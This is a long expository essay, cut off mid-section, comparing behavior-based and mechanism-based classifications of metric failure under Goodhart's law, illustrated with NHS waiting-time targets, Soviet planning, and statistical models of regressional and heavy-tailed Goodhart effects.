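# Two ways to classify metric failure: by what agents do, and by statistical and causal mechanism

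## What a metric failure is, and two questions one can ask about it

A metric failure happens when using a number to steer people or machines makes it stop tracking the thing it stood for. School tests are the usual example. Scores may be a fair guide to what pupils have learned until a school's reputation depends on them and teachers start teaching to the test. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) points out that the breakdown is often only partial. A number that has partly failed can therefore still be worth having.

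Researchers have classified these failures in two ways. Scholars of management and public administration mostly use a behavior classification, which lists what the measured people do, such as neglecting work that nobody counts. The best-known scheme in AI safety, from *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), is a mechanism classification. Its four types differ in how the statistical or causal link between the metric and what it is meant to measure breaks. Both classifications need the same few terms, which are introduced below with the example of a hospital waiting-time target.

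### The four-hour target

Hospitals in England have a target to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of accident and emergency (A&E) patients within four hours of arrival. According to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026), the National Health Service (NHS) last met this target in 2013-14. In 2025-26 the figure was 74.9%, and the interim target is now 85% by 2028-29.

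The health service presumably wants emergency care that comes soon enough to do patients good. That is its goal, which here means whatever the person or body using a metric is really after. A metric, or proxy, is a measurable quantity used in place of the goal, in this case the share of patients dealt with inside four hours. There is a reason for choosing this metric. The National Audit Office's press release, *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for*, cites an official analysis in which people who waited 12 hours or more were twice as likely to die within 30 days of leaving A&E as people who waited two. Some of that gap may reflect how ill the long waiters were to begin with, but few would argue that long waits are harmless.

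Braganza's *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022) gives two general reasons for not measuring the goal itself. A score that has to settle a competition now cannot include outcomes that appear later, and whoever compiles the score has limited resources. For example, a shift manager can use a clock reading immediately, but deaths within 30 days are known too late to guide decisions during the shift.

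The regulator is whoever sets the metric and acts on it, here NHS England, the body that oversees the service. The agent is the person, organization or program that faces consequences for its score, here an NHS trust, which runs one or more hospitals, or a manager within a trust. An optimizer is any process that pushes a metric up, with or without aims or foresight. A manager who reorganizes the front desk to cut waits is an optimizer. So is a scheduling program that has no concept of a patient but tries thousands of bed allocations and keeps the one with the best four-hour figure.

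The target did some good. *Who breaches the four-hour emergency department wait time target?*, a study of 374,000 attendances at one English department, notes that earlier research consistently found shorter waits after the target was introduced in 2005. It is still disputed whether patients' health also improved.

### Goodhart and Campbell

In 1975, Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote for a conference in Australia that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" to control something. In his career memoir, *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997), he calls the line a jocular footnote and explains where it came from.

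The regularity was the demand for money, meaning the amount of money people hold at given incomes and interest rates. Around 1970 Goodhart and his colleagues estimated it for Britain and found it quite stable, both for a narrow measure of money, M1, and for a broad one, £M3, which included deposits that earn interest. The Bank concluded from this that the authorities could control the money supply through interest rates and drop their direct limits on bank lending, which they did in 1971. Banks then competed hard for deposits by offering much better rates. £M3 rose sharply in 1972 and 1973, and its equation failed within a couple of years of being estimated, while the one for M1 held. Goodhart noticed that in most developed countries the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

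Goodhart's critics attributed the British episode to lax monetary policy, but he thought the change of rules explained a large part of it. On his account, no bank had to falsify anything, and the original finding was not due to chance. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that such a regularity can be genuine and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

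Donald Campbell, an American social scientist who wrote about the evaluation of public programs in the same decade, described a different problem. He argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His examples involve people under pressure. He described police departments that put off recording complaints until they had solved them, and teaching contractors, paid by pupils' test gains, who taught the answers to the test.

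Goodhart describes a regularity collapsing, while Campbell describes people corrupting an indicator. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) illustrates this contrast with a classroom where students who sit near the front tend to get better grades. If the teacher moves the weakest students to the front, the relation will probably vanish. If the teacher instead announces that part of the grade will depend on seat position, students have a reason to sit in front, and grades become a worse measure of learning. In both cases seating changes without affecting how much students learn, but the students cause the change only in the second. The best-known paraphrase of Goodhart's law, Marilyn Strathern's "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", fits both cases and doesn't distinguish between them.

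### Both questions put to the hospital

For any metric failure, one can ask what the measured party did and how the link between the metric and the goal broke.

Some well-documented cases come from emergency departments. New Zealand set a similar target in 2009, with a limit of six hours, and Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, examined the recorded lengths of stay at four hospitals. Of the patients whose recorded stay was between 360 and 369 minutes, about a tenth should show exactly 360, but at one hospital the share peaked at 24%. The researchers also measured the spike just before the limit. They took the percentage of admitted patients whose recorded stay ended in the last 15 minutes before six hours and subtracted the average for the 15-minute periods on either side. The difference was almost zero at all four hospitals in 2009.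 By 2012 it was around four percentage points at three of them and more than eight at the fourth.

These patterns came from clock-stopping, in which staff enter a departure time for a patient who is still in the department, and from moving patients who were about to exceed the limit into a short-stay unit attached to the department.

Boothman, Pinedo and Boyle (2025), in *Capital Incentive Schemes*, studied a £150 million fund that NHS England divided among trusts with high or improving scores for 2024-25. They warn that a modest four-hour target tempts departments to put patients they can deal with quickly ahead of sicker ones who need a bed. They also found that a few of the trusts that won awards for high performance were women's and children's trusts, which can hit the target more easily every month because they treat a narrower range of patients.

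| Case | What did the measured party do? | How did the link break? |
|---|---|---|
| Clock-stopping | Staff entered a false departure time | The recorded time changed and the wait did not |
| Transfer to a short-stay unit | Staff moved the patient to beat the limit | Leaving the department stopped meaning that the patient's wait for care was over |
| Quick patients first | Staff shifted effort away from sicker patients | The metric counts every patient equally, so it can rise while the most harmful waits get no shorter |
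| Specialist trusts win awards | Nothing new | Picking the highest scores also picks the easiest mix of patients |

The two questions group the cases differently. Clock-stopping involves a false record and a transfer involves a real bed, so a disciplinary panel would treat them very differently. But their mechanisms are much alike, because in both somebody changes the recorded time by a route that bypasses the patient's care. The specialist trusts are even harder to classify by behavior alone, because they carried on as before and the failure came from how NHS England used the ranking.

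Evidence can also leave both questions open. Boothman and colleagues report that average four-hour performance in England rose from 72% to 74% between 2023-24 and 2024-25, while the share of patients waiting 12 hours or more rose by half a percentage point. Staff would produce that pattern by putting patients who can be treated quickly first, but a shortage of beds for the sickest patients could also produce it, even if nobody responded to the target.

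### What "strategic" means

Writers on metrics often call the measured people strategic, but the word is useful only if it is defined narrowly. An agent is strategic when it predicts how the regulator will use the metric and chooses its actions accordingly, for its own ends. Manheim and Garrabrant include the same foresight in their definition of adversarial misalignment, a type of failure in which an agent acts "knowing" that the regulator will select on the metric.

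Both parts of the definition matter. The British banks of 1972 had ends of their own, but they weren't strategic toward £M3, because they raised deposit rates to win customers and didn't need to consider what the Bank of England meant to do with the metric. A nurse may know exactly how NHS England will interpret the four-hour figure, but if she wants just what NHS England wants and records every wait accurately, she isn't strategic either, because she has no separate end to serve. Strategic behaviour need not be dishonest. A trust that opens extra beds in March because it expects a bonus for that month is strategic, and its patients are better off for it.

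Agents can also respond to feedback without acting strategically. A hospital department might try out staff rotas more or less at random and keep any rota after which the monthly figure went up. Over a few years it could end up putting quick patients first without anyone having asked what the figure was for. In principle, announcing that nobody will look at next month's figure would distinguish the two cases. A strategic agent would change its behaviour straight away, while the department would carry on until its feedback changed. John and colleagues argue that pressure on a proxy arises wherever incentives or selection rest on an imperfect one, and their cases include the peacock's tail, which no peacock plans.

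The evidence for strategy is usually indirect. One part of the English fund rewarded performance in March 2025 alone, and one trust went from 67.1% in February to 88.4% in March. Three trusts that rose into the top ten that month dropped out again in April. Boothman and colleagues acknowledge that winter pressures were easing, but think the timing suggests a deliberate push for the money. Whether gaming counts as strategic also depends on whom one treats as the agent. Tenbensel and colleagues traced the highest levels of gaming to the plans of senior managers more than to the motives of frontline staff, so a hospital can act strategically while the clerk who enters the data is only following instructions.

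### What a classification is for

The categories in a classification of metric failures should not overlap, and together they should cover every case. Different people should put the same case in the same category, and knowing the category should help someone choose a remedy.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that their types often occur together. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because a hospital can both stop clocks and neglect its sickest patients. Overlap is a problem when a single act fits two categories equally well. As for coverage, Garrabrant's first version of the scheme listed "(at least) four" mechanisms, which left room for more. The specialist trusts are hard to place in a list of behaviors because they did nothing new.

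Agreement between users is probably the test people apply least often. Tenbensel and colleagues collect several definitions of gaming from earlier writers. Kelman and Friedman define it as making measured performance look better than it is. Mannion and Braithwaite add a motive, the pursuit of strategic advantage. An auditor who has both the true and the recorded times can apply the first definition, but would need to know what people were thinking to apply the second. Users may disagree even when they know the facts of a case. For example, some patients referred by a family doctor went straight through the emergency department to a short-stay unit. Tenbensel and colleagues regard this as legitimate clinical practice but still count it as gaming, because such patients should never have entered the emergency figures. Another team might well have decided it was not gaming.

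Remedies differ from case to case. Tenbensel and colleagues recommend independent checks on recorded times, which would catch clock-stopping but do little about patients whom staff really did move. For the specialist trusts, the regulator would have to act, and Boothman and colleagues suggest excluding them from the competition or adjusting their scores. To protect sicker patients, they want any four-hour award to depend on 12-hour waits as well. Under the March 2026 fund, for example, a trust could qualify if it dealt with 90% of patients within four hours and fewer than 5% waited 12 hours. Waits of 12 hours or more fell slightly compared with the previous March, according to *Minor, incentive-driven improvements in A&E performance 'no cause for celebration'* (2026) by the Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM), the specialty's professional body. More than 135,000 people still waited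 that long in the month.

A remedy for a metric failure will not work if it addresses the wrong cause. At Homerton, a hospital in east London, the board attributed the hospital's longest waits mainly to delayed discharges, rising demand and more complex patients. Hackney Citizen's *A target that rewards the least sick* (2026) reports that patients who were medically ready to leave occupied one bed in six. Stricter checks on recorded waiting times would not have freed any of those beds.

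## Field studies of organizations: lists of what measured people do

Most classifications of behavior come from studies of public services, many of them British, and from older studies of Soviet factories. *On the unintended consequences of publishing performance data in the public sector* (Smith, 1995) lists eight things that can go wrong when a government publishes performance figures. Peter Smith, an economist at the University of York, did not object to publication, but he expected most schemes to fail unless their designers took these problems seriously.

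### Smith's eight consequences

The table gives a definition and a British example for each entry. Some of the wording comes from two later papers Smith co-wrote, *The NHS Performance Framework* (Goddard, Mannion and Smith, 1998) and *Performance Measurement in the New NHS* (Goddard and Smith, 2001). The example of ossification also comes from the 2001 paper.

| Consequence | Definition | Example |
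|---|---|---|
| Tunnel vision | Staff concentrate on what the scheme quantifies and neglect the rest | Schools influence truancy, and through it wider social problems, but targets for schools are narrower than that |
| Suboptimization | Managers pursue local objectives at the expense of the whole organization | Local benefit offices resisted new technology because retraining staff threatened their targets for settling claims quickly |
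| Myopia | Short-term targets displace long-term aims | A report proposed judging the police by the share of reported crimes that end in prosecution, although police work can take years to show results |
| Measure fixation | Staff pursue the measure of success and lose sight of the objective behind it | After the NHS set a two-year limit on waits for an operation, hospitals postponed the consultation that started the clock |
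| Misrepresentation | Staff manipulate the data, by creative reporting or by fraud | Doctors may have let the definition of a mortality rate influence how they reported the timing of deaths |
| Misinterpretation | The regulator draws wrong conclusions because it cannot allow for everything that affects a score | The government presented percentages for seven-year-olds' attainment, which invite comparison between schools in very different circumstances |
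| Gaming | Managers alter their behavior to gain a strategic advantage | A school that cuts its costs this year may face a tougher target next year, so its managers hold back |
| Ossification | A rigid measurement scheme paralyzes the organization | A hospital judged on its rate of day surgery in gynecology has a reason not to adopt techniques that need only an outpatient visit |

Only some of these examples describe things that happened. The benefit offices did resist, and van Thiel and Leeuw (2002) retell the waiting-list case in *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector*. In their retelling, the average wait did not fall, because part of it now came before measurement began. The examples about school costs and police prosecutions are arguments about what managers would have reason to do.

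Smith also grouped the eight consequences by cause. He attributed misinterpretation and gaming to the controller's inability to process performance data correctly, and ossification to an inability to respond to new circumstances. Gaming fits the first cause because the controller often cannot check a manager's excuses. A school manager can blame a failure to cut costs on local conditions, and there is often no comparable school to test the claim against. Holding back benefits the manager only because the controller cannot tell a difficult year from a year of little effort. In this grouping, three of the eight consequences depend at least partly on failings of the regulator or its scheme, and misinterpretation requires no response from the measured party at all.

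### Maternity units and eight hospital trusts

Two years earlier, Smith had published a case study of how managers in NHS maternity services responded to one long-established figure, the perinatal mortality rate, which measures deaths around the time of birth. He looked for seven distortions that he had drawn from the literature on management control and Soviet planning, and he detected many of them.

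According to Goddard and colleagues' summary, he found that managers concentrated on perinatal mortality at the expense of other aspects of their service, gave long-term outcomes less attention than before, and thought less about how their actions affected other parts of the health service. The evidence of misrepresentation was weaker. The rate leaves out the first 28 weeks of pregnancy, and there was some suggestion that this cut-off influenced when doctors recorded a death as having occurred. A death rate seems about as firm a measure as a health service could have, yet even this one appears to have drawn attention away from other things. A case study of one service cannot show how often the same thing happens elsewhere.

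Goddard and colleagues then looked for five of Smith's categories of behavior in eight general hospitals. They asked two regional offices of the NHS to nominate four hospitals each, covering a wide range of performance, and held 41 interviews with managers, doctors, nurses and the officials who oversaw them. Interviewees described all five behaviors. One tactic for shortening the waiting list at low cost was to treat all the cataract patients and leave those who needed more expensive operations. Some hospitals kept a "pending list" of patients waiting to join the waiting list. Because national returns included only the first procedure entered for each patient, staff who wanted a low rate for a particular minor operation could enter it second, without making a false entry.

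Some hospitals had reasons to do worse on the measures. Those that missed waiting targets were more likely to get extra money, and several chief executives said it was easy to lengthen a list to argue for a share. One hospital that had started near the top of the efficiency tables saw little scope for further gains, so it planned to let its position fall for a while and get credit for improving later. A finance director at a health authority admitted colluding with a hospital to misrepresent the hospital's efficiency figures. The authority bought care from the hospital and was supposed to hold it to account, but it colluded because it gained resources itself by showing increases in care. In the terms used so far, the authority was a regulator toward the hospital and an agent toward the ministry.

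These interviews show that people inside the organizations recognized Smith's headings. Van Thiel and Leeuw cite a similar result from Fitz-Gibbon's survey of 104 British primary school head teachers, whose free comments mentioned every one of Smith's consequences except ossification. But free comments include only what respondents have noticed and are willing to write down. Ossification may be harder to notice from the inside, since the evidence for it would be innovations that nobody tried.

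The headings also overlap. When hospitals had to attend to emergency patients within five minutes, some employed a "hello nurse" to make contact with each new arrival in time. Goddard and colleagues reported this as tunnel vision in 1998, but Goddard and Smith used it as their example of measure fixation in 2001. Either label is defensible, because employing the nurse used money that could have gone elsewhere and met the letter of the target without its purpose. Other users of the list will probably disagree more, since even two people who helped to develop it filed one case under two headings.

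Goddard and Smith added a ninth consequence, complacency, in which an organization that compares adequately with others stops trying to improve. To remedy this, they proposed targets that required an organization to keep improving on its own record. They noted that this would encourage gaming, since a good year would raise the next year's target.

### From Soviet factories to English hospitals

The best-known evidence on health targets comes from a period of much stronger pressure. From 2001 the Department of Health in England published an annual rating of zero to three stars for each NHS organization. The rating combined about 50 kinds of targets, but a few key ones, mostly on waiting times, counted most. Managers of low-rated organizations faced public shaming and a greater risk of dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) called this regime "targets and terror",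 compared it to Soviet planning, and took three categories from studies of the Soviet economy.

Ratchet effects arise when a central authority bases next year's target on this year's performance. Managers who expect to stay in their posts then have a reason not to beat the target by much. The economist Alec Nove wrote in 1958 that a wise Soviet director would exceed the plan by 5% but never by 25%. Threshold effects are changes in how performance is distributed around a target. Poor performers have to improve, but those already above the target can let their performance slip down to it. Output distortions occur when an organization meets its targets by sacrificing important work that nobody measures, as when Soviet factories neglected quality.

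A regulator cannot easily avoid both threshold and ratchet effects. If it gives every hospital the same target, good hospitals can coast, but if it bases each target on the hospital's own record, hospitals have a reason to hold back.

Bevan and Hood used existing data. They compared published figures from before and after the star ratings began, and compared England with the rest of the United Kingdom, which had none. They then compared these figures with surveys, audits and inspection reports.

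| Target | Reported performance | What other sources found |
|---|---|---|
| Four hours in A&E | The share of patients staying longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in April to June 2004 | In 2004-05 the official figure for patients inside the limit was 96%, but only 77% of surveyed patients reported such a stay |
| Ambulance within eight minutes for 75% of life-threatening calls | Some trusts managed only 40% in 1999-2000; the worst managed nearly 70% in 2002-03 | Inspectors found evidence that a third of trusts had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes |
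| Maximum wait for a planned operation | In March 2003 almost nobody in England had waited over 12 months, against 10% of those waiting in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland | Spot checks at 41 trusts found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three |

Ambulance response times normally tail off unevenly, with fewer calls at each later minute, but the suspect trusts had a spike at eight minutes. This strongly suggested that somebody had moved calls from just over the limit to just under it. The trusts also differed in what they called life-threatening, from fewer than 10% of emergency calls in some places to more than 50% in others, so their percentages were not quite comparable.

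In A&E, Bevan and Hood counted five responses as gaming. Departures peaked at four hours. Hospitals drafted in extra staff and canceled operations during the week when the government was measuring. Some made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time. To meet a separate limit on waits for a bed, at least one hospital put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. These responses could affect patients very differently. Extra staff presumably helped the patients who came that week, whereas a queue of ambulances could delay help for someone seriously ill elsewhere.

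Their most serious case of output distortion came from an eye department. The hospital met its target for new outpatients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Incident reports showed that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, which is probably an undercount.

Bevan and Hood had less evidence for the other two Soviet categories. For the ratchet, they relied on an earlier study of cost targets in the 1990s. For the threshold effect, they pointed out that ambulance trusts seemed to aim for 75% and no more. Some trusts had allegedly moved depots from the countryside into towns, which would raise the overall figure but make rural patients wait longer.

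The comparison with Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland makes it unlikely that the English figures simply followed a UK-wide trend. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, made the same comparison for the eight-minute target, which all four countries had adopted. Only England met it, and the others missed by wide margins. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that performance measures have an effect when they can damage reputations. That seems right, but the threat gave English managers a reason to adjust the records as well as to speed up ambulances, and a comparison of reported figures cannot separate the two.

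Bevan and Hood make this point in general terms. When an organization reports that it has met its targets, a regulator looking only at the report cannot distinguish between four situations:

- Everything is as the regulator would wish.
- The measured work is good, but unmeasured work has become unacceptably bad.
- The figures are good, but what staff did to produce them defeats the purpose of the target.
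- The organization missed the target and hid this by manipulating the data.

Regular independent checks on the data would have helped with the last of these, but England had none at the time. Bevan and Hood call this gap the "audit hole" and suggest that it may have suited the government not to check. Soviet supervisors had also knowingly allowed gaming, because their own superiors judged them by the same figures.

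### Four kinds of motive

Which of the four situations is likely depends on who works in the service. Bevan and Hood divide providers into four types. Saints may not share all the regulator's goals, but they volunteer their failures. Honest triers broadly share the goals and do not volunteer their failures or doctor the data. Reactive gamers also broadly share the goals but game targets when they have a reason and an opportunity. Rational maniacs do not share the goals, and they manipulate data to conceal what they are doing.

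Each type has an example. St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to bad results in its heart and lung transplant program and suspended the program on its own initiative. The Bristol Royal Infirmary did not try to hide its very high death rates in children's heart surgery during the 1990s. Many local health bodies responded to a rule that family doctors should see patients within 48 hours by refusing to book appointments any further ahead. The example of a rational maniac is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 of his patients and seems to have been able to stop when he came under suspicion.

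Only the appointments case is a response to a target. Bevan and Hood acknowledge that none of the failures at Bristol, at St George's or in Shipman's practice would have lowered a star rating. The examples show that people with such different motives exist, but they reveal little about how each type behaves under a target.

Bevan and Hood borrow Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good, to argue that saints and honest triers learn that they lose out by not gaming, and over time become reactive gamers. This is plausible, because an honest trust with mediocre figures would have watched others win three stars with adjusted figures. It also fits Soviet history. One scholar found that many managers gave planners truthful information in some periods, but that such periods were exceptional.

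The direct evidence is thin, however. Bevan and Hood estimate that between 7% and 33% of organizations gamed in the studies they cite, and they say the share seemed to be rising. The lower figure corresponds to three trusts out of 41 that deliberately misreported waiting lists, and the upper one to a third of ambulance trusts that corrected response times. These figures come from different services and detection methods, so they do not show a trend. Testing for one would require following the same organizations over several years with the same audit. Bevan and Hood also acknowledge that they cannot estimate how many providers belong to each type.

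There is some evidence of people refusing to game a metric. In interviews that Goddard and colleagues conducted before the star ratings began, a medical director said a colleague had proposed admitting more emergency patients to raise the hospital's activity figures. He refused because it was poor clinical practice, but also because he thought they would get caught. Even from his own account, we can't tell whether he was an honest trier or a reactive gamer without an opportunity.

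### Later tests for crowding at a target

Threshold effects are the easiest of these behaviors to look for in published statistics, because cases should visibly pile up at a known point. The King's Fund, a health think tank, cites an official 2009 analysis of when patients left A&E in England. Of those admitted to a ward, 66% left in the last ten minutes before the four-hour limit, compared with 21% of all patients.

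Quinn, Bird and Lilford (2024), in *Effect of cancer waiting time standards in the English National Health Service*, tested whether unusually many hospital trusts had only just met their targets. They calculated the percentage of patients each trust had dealt with inside three cancer waiting limits, for every financial year from 2010-11 to 2022-23. The test estimates the density of trusts at each level of performance, separately on either side of the target, and checks whether the two estimates meet at the target. If nobody is reacting to the target, the density should pass through it smoothly, without a jump.

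| Standard | Target | Penalty per patient | Years with significant crowding |
|---|---|---|---|
| See a specialist within 2 weeks of referral | 93% | £200 | 3 of 13 |
| Start treatment within 31 days of the decision to treat | 96% | £1,000 | 3 of 13 |
| Start treatment within 62 days of referral | 85% | £1,000 | 13 of 13 |

Quinn and colleagues conclude that threshold effects are not inevitable. Penalties alone do not explain the differences, since the 31-day and 62-day standards carried the same one, and the crowding at 62 days continued during the pandemic, when the NHS had suspended them. They suspect some combination of causes: the 62-day period includes several steps at which a hospital can speed up a case, and the target was harder to meet than the others but left more room above it. They did not test these explanations against one another, and they recommend randomized trials of different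 target designs.

The same group had earlier found a spike of hospitals at another target, which required that 92% of patients on the list for planned treatment had waited less than 18 weeks. Edwards and Black (2023), in *Targets*, discuss that study and interpret the spike as a sign that hospitals chose some patients to meet the target and not by clinical need. They also stress that the response depends on where a hospital starts, since one with no chance of meeting the target may put its effort elsewhere. This fits the later history, in which the spike lasted until the pandemic, when most hospitals fell far short of 92%.

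A spike at the target does not show how trusts got there. Weak trusts may have improved just enough, strong trusts may have let standards slip, or trusts may have altered their records. The target was meant to produce the first of these. A more convincing design tests whether the spike moves when the target changes. Quinn and colleagues cite a study of vaccination targets for hospital staff in which the government changed the required rate from year to year and the spike moved with it. That is hard to explain unless hospitals were responding to the target, but they may have vaccinated more people or just counted them differently.

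### Entries that are not behavior

Misinterpretation and ossification are not the only entries in these lists that need no action by the measured party. van Thiel and Leeuw describe a "performance paradox", in which the correlation between an indicator and actual performance becomes weak. Following work by Meyer and Gupta, they give four processes that wear an indicator out:

- Positive learning: everybody gets better at the job, until the indicator no longer separates good performers from bad.
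- Perverse learning: people find out what the indicator covers and use that knowledge to manipulate their assessment.
- Selection: better performers replace poor ones, which again leaves few differences for the indicator to detect.
- Suppression: those in charge ignore differences in performance.

Only perverse learning resembles the behaviors in Smith's list. In positive learning and selection, the indicator has become less useful because the service has improved.

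In their example from the Dutch police, the percentage of crimes solved was falling, which looked like a decline in performance. Over the same period, the number of offenders arrested, prosecuted and punished had risen. The two figures diverged because crime had become more violent, and the indicator gave a serious crime no more weight than a minor one. The police were also catching more people who had committed a crime together, as vandals often do, so each arrest solved fewer crimes on average. The researchers who analyzed the figures concluded that the indicator was a poor measure and that the police were not performing badly.

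An older list has even less to do with behavior. In 1991 Bouckaert and Balk described 13 "diseases" of measuring public productivity. According to van Thiel and Leeuw, these come from wrong assumptions, measurement errors, and problems with the content, position and number of measures. The Pangloss disease, named after Voltaire's optimist, is the belief that there is no need to measure government because somebody would already have changed it if it were inefficient. The Mandelbrot disease, named after the mathematician, occurs when results depend on how finely one measures. Northern Britain appeared to have more fires than other parts of Europe because it had a better statistical method for counting them.

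van Thiel and Leeuw try to bring order to this by separating unintended paradoxes from deliberate ones. The police case is unintended, and the postponed hospital consultations are deliberate. The division gets difficult with job centers. These are supposed to help the people who most need it, but their score is the number of clients placed in work, so they do best by taking clients who would find work easily. van Thiel and Leeuw first call this an unintended result of the indicators, and later use it to illustrate "cream skimming", which they list among the deliberate strategies. Both descriptions may be true of different job centers, or of the politicians who chose the indicator and the staff who responded to it. The placement figures would look alike in either case.

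### How common, and how deliberate

Case reports can prove that a behavior occurs: one well-documented case at an eye department is enough to show that a waiting-time target can cause patients to lose their sight. But cases come to light through scandals, complaints and inspections, so they are a poor guide to how often the behavior occurs. The National Audit Office found in 2001 that nine trusts had adjusted waiting lists improperly. At five of them, this came to light only after pressure from outsiders, and three of the nine had been doing it for about three years or more. Nobody knows how many other trusts did the same and went unnoticed.

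Statistics for a whole country avoid that bias, but they can miss behavior that differs from place to place. Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, studied the English four-hour target using data from all 155 hospital trusts. Waits improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of the harmful side effects critics had predicted. *Implementing performance improvement in New Zealand emergency departments*, the plan for a study of New Zealand's equivalent target, objects that Kelman and Friedman examined only deaths and admissions, and that gaming may not show up in an average if each hospital does it differently.

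Both positions have some merit. If the four-hour target had commonly caused deaths, the study should have had a fair chance of detecting it, which makes its result useful in a literature that consists mostly of accounts of harm. But a false departure time need not affect deaths or admissions. *New Zealand's emergency department target* later compared two measures of length of stay at four hospitals, the officially reported stay and a total that included time in short-stay units. The total stay fell from 2008 to 2010 and then stopped falling, while the reported stay kept falling through 2011 and 2012. Greater use of short-stay units accounted for most of the gap. The target therefore brought a real improvement at first, but the later improvement was mainly in the reported figures.

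The result also depends on which behaviors a researcher counts. The working-paper version of *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* divides all dysfunction into effort substitution, which means doing less of the work that isn't measured, and gaming, defined narrowly as making performance look better than it is. This scheme is simpler than Smith's list, but a hospital that holds back to avoid a higher target next year fits neither category. Bevan and Hood use "gaming" more broadly, for most of what Smith lists, including the neglect of unmeasured work. Estimates of how common gaming is are therefore hard to compare, even between studies of the same hospitals.

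It is harder to establish whether people meant to distort a measure than how often they distorted it. The improper adjustments to waiting lists in 2001 ranged from junior staff following an established but mistaken procedure to apparently deliberate manipulation, and both affected the published list in the same way. *Perversity in public service performance measurement* (2005) discusses how performance measurement systems can go wrong even when everyone means well.

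Interviews reveal more about motives, at least for people who are willing to talk. One medical director told Goddard and colleagues that he had scandalized his junior colleagues by proposing to invent the figures on patients' complaints to save five hours' work. He thought the exercise was pointless bureaucracy and had nothing to gain except time. Most of the others who altered data said they were only "massaging" it. Many of the junior doctors did not know what the indicators were, so they could hardly have distorted them on purpose. But someone further up the line who did know could still change a doctor's or nurse's truthful entry.

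## Definitions and toy models: sorting failures by how the link breaks

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted his mechanism classification online in December 2017. His earlier *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* had three types, and the new version added a fourth for mistakes about causes. In 2018 Manheim and Garrabrant gave each type a simple mathematical model and split all but the first into subtypes.

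In their set-up, a regulator chooses among possible states of the world. A state can be any option, such as a job applicant or a bridge design. The regulator cannot observe a state's goal value, G, but can observe its metric value, M. It accepts only states whose M is at or above a cutoff it sets, so a higher cutoff means stronger selection.

### Regressional failure

In the regressional type, the metric equals the goal plus normally distributed noise:

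M = G + noise

A state can score highly because its goal value is high or because its noise is high, and the top-scoring states tend to have some of both. The goal value the regulator gets is therefore lower than the score.

Suppose the goal and noise are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The variances add, so the metric has a variance of 2, half of which comes from the goal. With normal distributions, the best estimate of the goal is the score multiplied by the goal's share of the variance. A score of 3 thus predicts a goal value of 1.5 and noise of 1.5. A regulator that accepts the top 1% of scores gets an average goal value of about 1.9. If it could select the top 1% on the goal itself, the average would be about 2.7.

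The right discount depends on how noisy the metric is. Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, imagines a government that runs trials of health treatments. If the noise in a trial has a standard deviation of 3, its variance is 9, and the treatment's true quality accounts for only a tenth of the total variance. A score of 3 then predicts a quality of 0.3. In a batch of 1,000 precise trials and 1,000 noisy ones, the ten highest raw scores would all come from noisy trials. Once each score is discounted for the noise in its trial, the ten highest would almost certainly all come from precise trials.

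Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, equate regressional failure with the optimizer's curse. Even when estimates are right on average, the estimate for whichever option looks best is, on average, too high. In their example, a coach recruits a basketball team on height alone. Height helps, but a coach who expects the general trend to hold for the chosen players will be disappointed. A Bayes estimate, which shrinks each score toward the average as in the calculations above, removes the predictable disappointment. The regulator still loses something because it cannot observe the goal, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard that loss as unavoidable with any inexact metric.

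*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this isn't Goodhart's law. Goodhart described a regularity that collapses under pressure, but the regularity holds in the worked case, where an extra point of score is worth half a point of goal whether the score is 1 or 10. The post would reserve the name for failures that go beyond the error expected from an imperfect correlation.

The objection is right about the slope, but the correlation does weaken. In the worked case, it is 0.71 across all states but only about 0.30 among the top 1% of scores, because those scores differ little from each other while the luck behind them varies as much as ever. The post mentions this effect but treats it as irrelevant. That is fair if the regulator only needs a good option, since it can take the highest score. But if it wants to rank its finalists, the metric is a much worse guide than the overall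 correlation suggests.

### When a high score becomes a bad sign

In the worked case, a higher score always predicts a higher goal value, but that depends on the noise being normal and on the regulator knowing how large it is. Neyman also considers a case where nobody knows how noisy each trial was. He draws the noise level from a log-normal distribution, so most trials are moderately noisy and a few are extremely noisy. The estimated quality of a treatment then rises with its score up to a score of about 2.8, where the estimate is 0.57, and falls after that, because a very high score is mostly evidence that the trial was very noisy.

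The general explanation is in the tails of the distributions, or how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Normal distributions are light-tailed, while returns on financial investments are heavy-tailed. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains why this matters when a score is the sum of goal and error. A normally distributed value that is at least four standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1% chance of being at least five above it, so a very high score most likely comes from moderate amounts of both goal and error. With heavy tails, it most likely comes from an enormous amount of one and an ordinary amount of the other. If the error has the heavier tail, the enormous amount is nearly always error.

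Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two results about this, both for errors that are independent of the goal. The first needs two conditions:

- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stricter than heavy-tailed. Two independent errors add up to more than some very large x about twice as often as a single error exceeds x.
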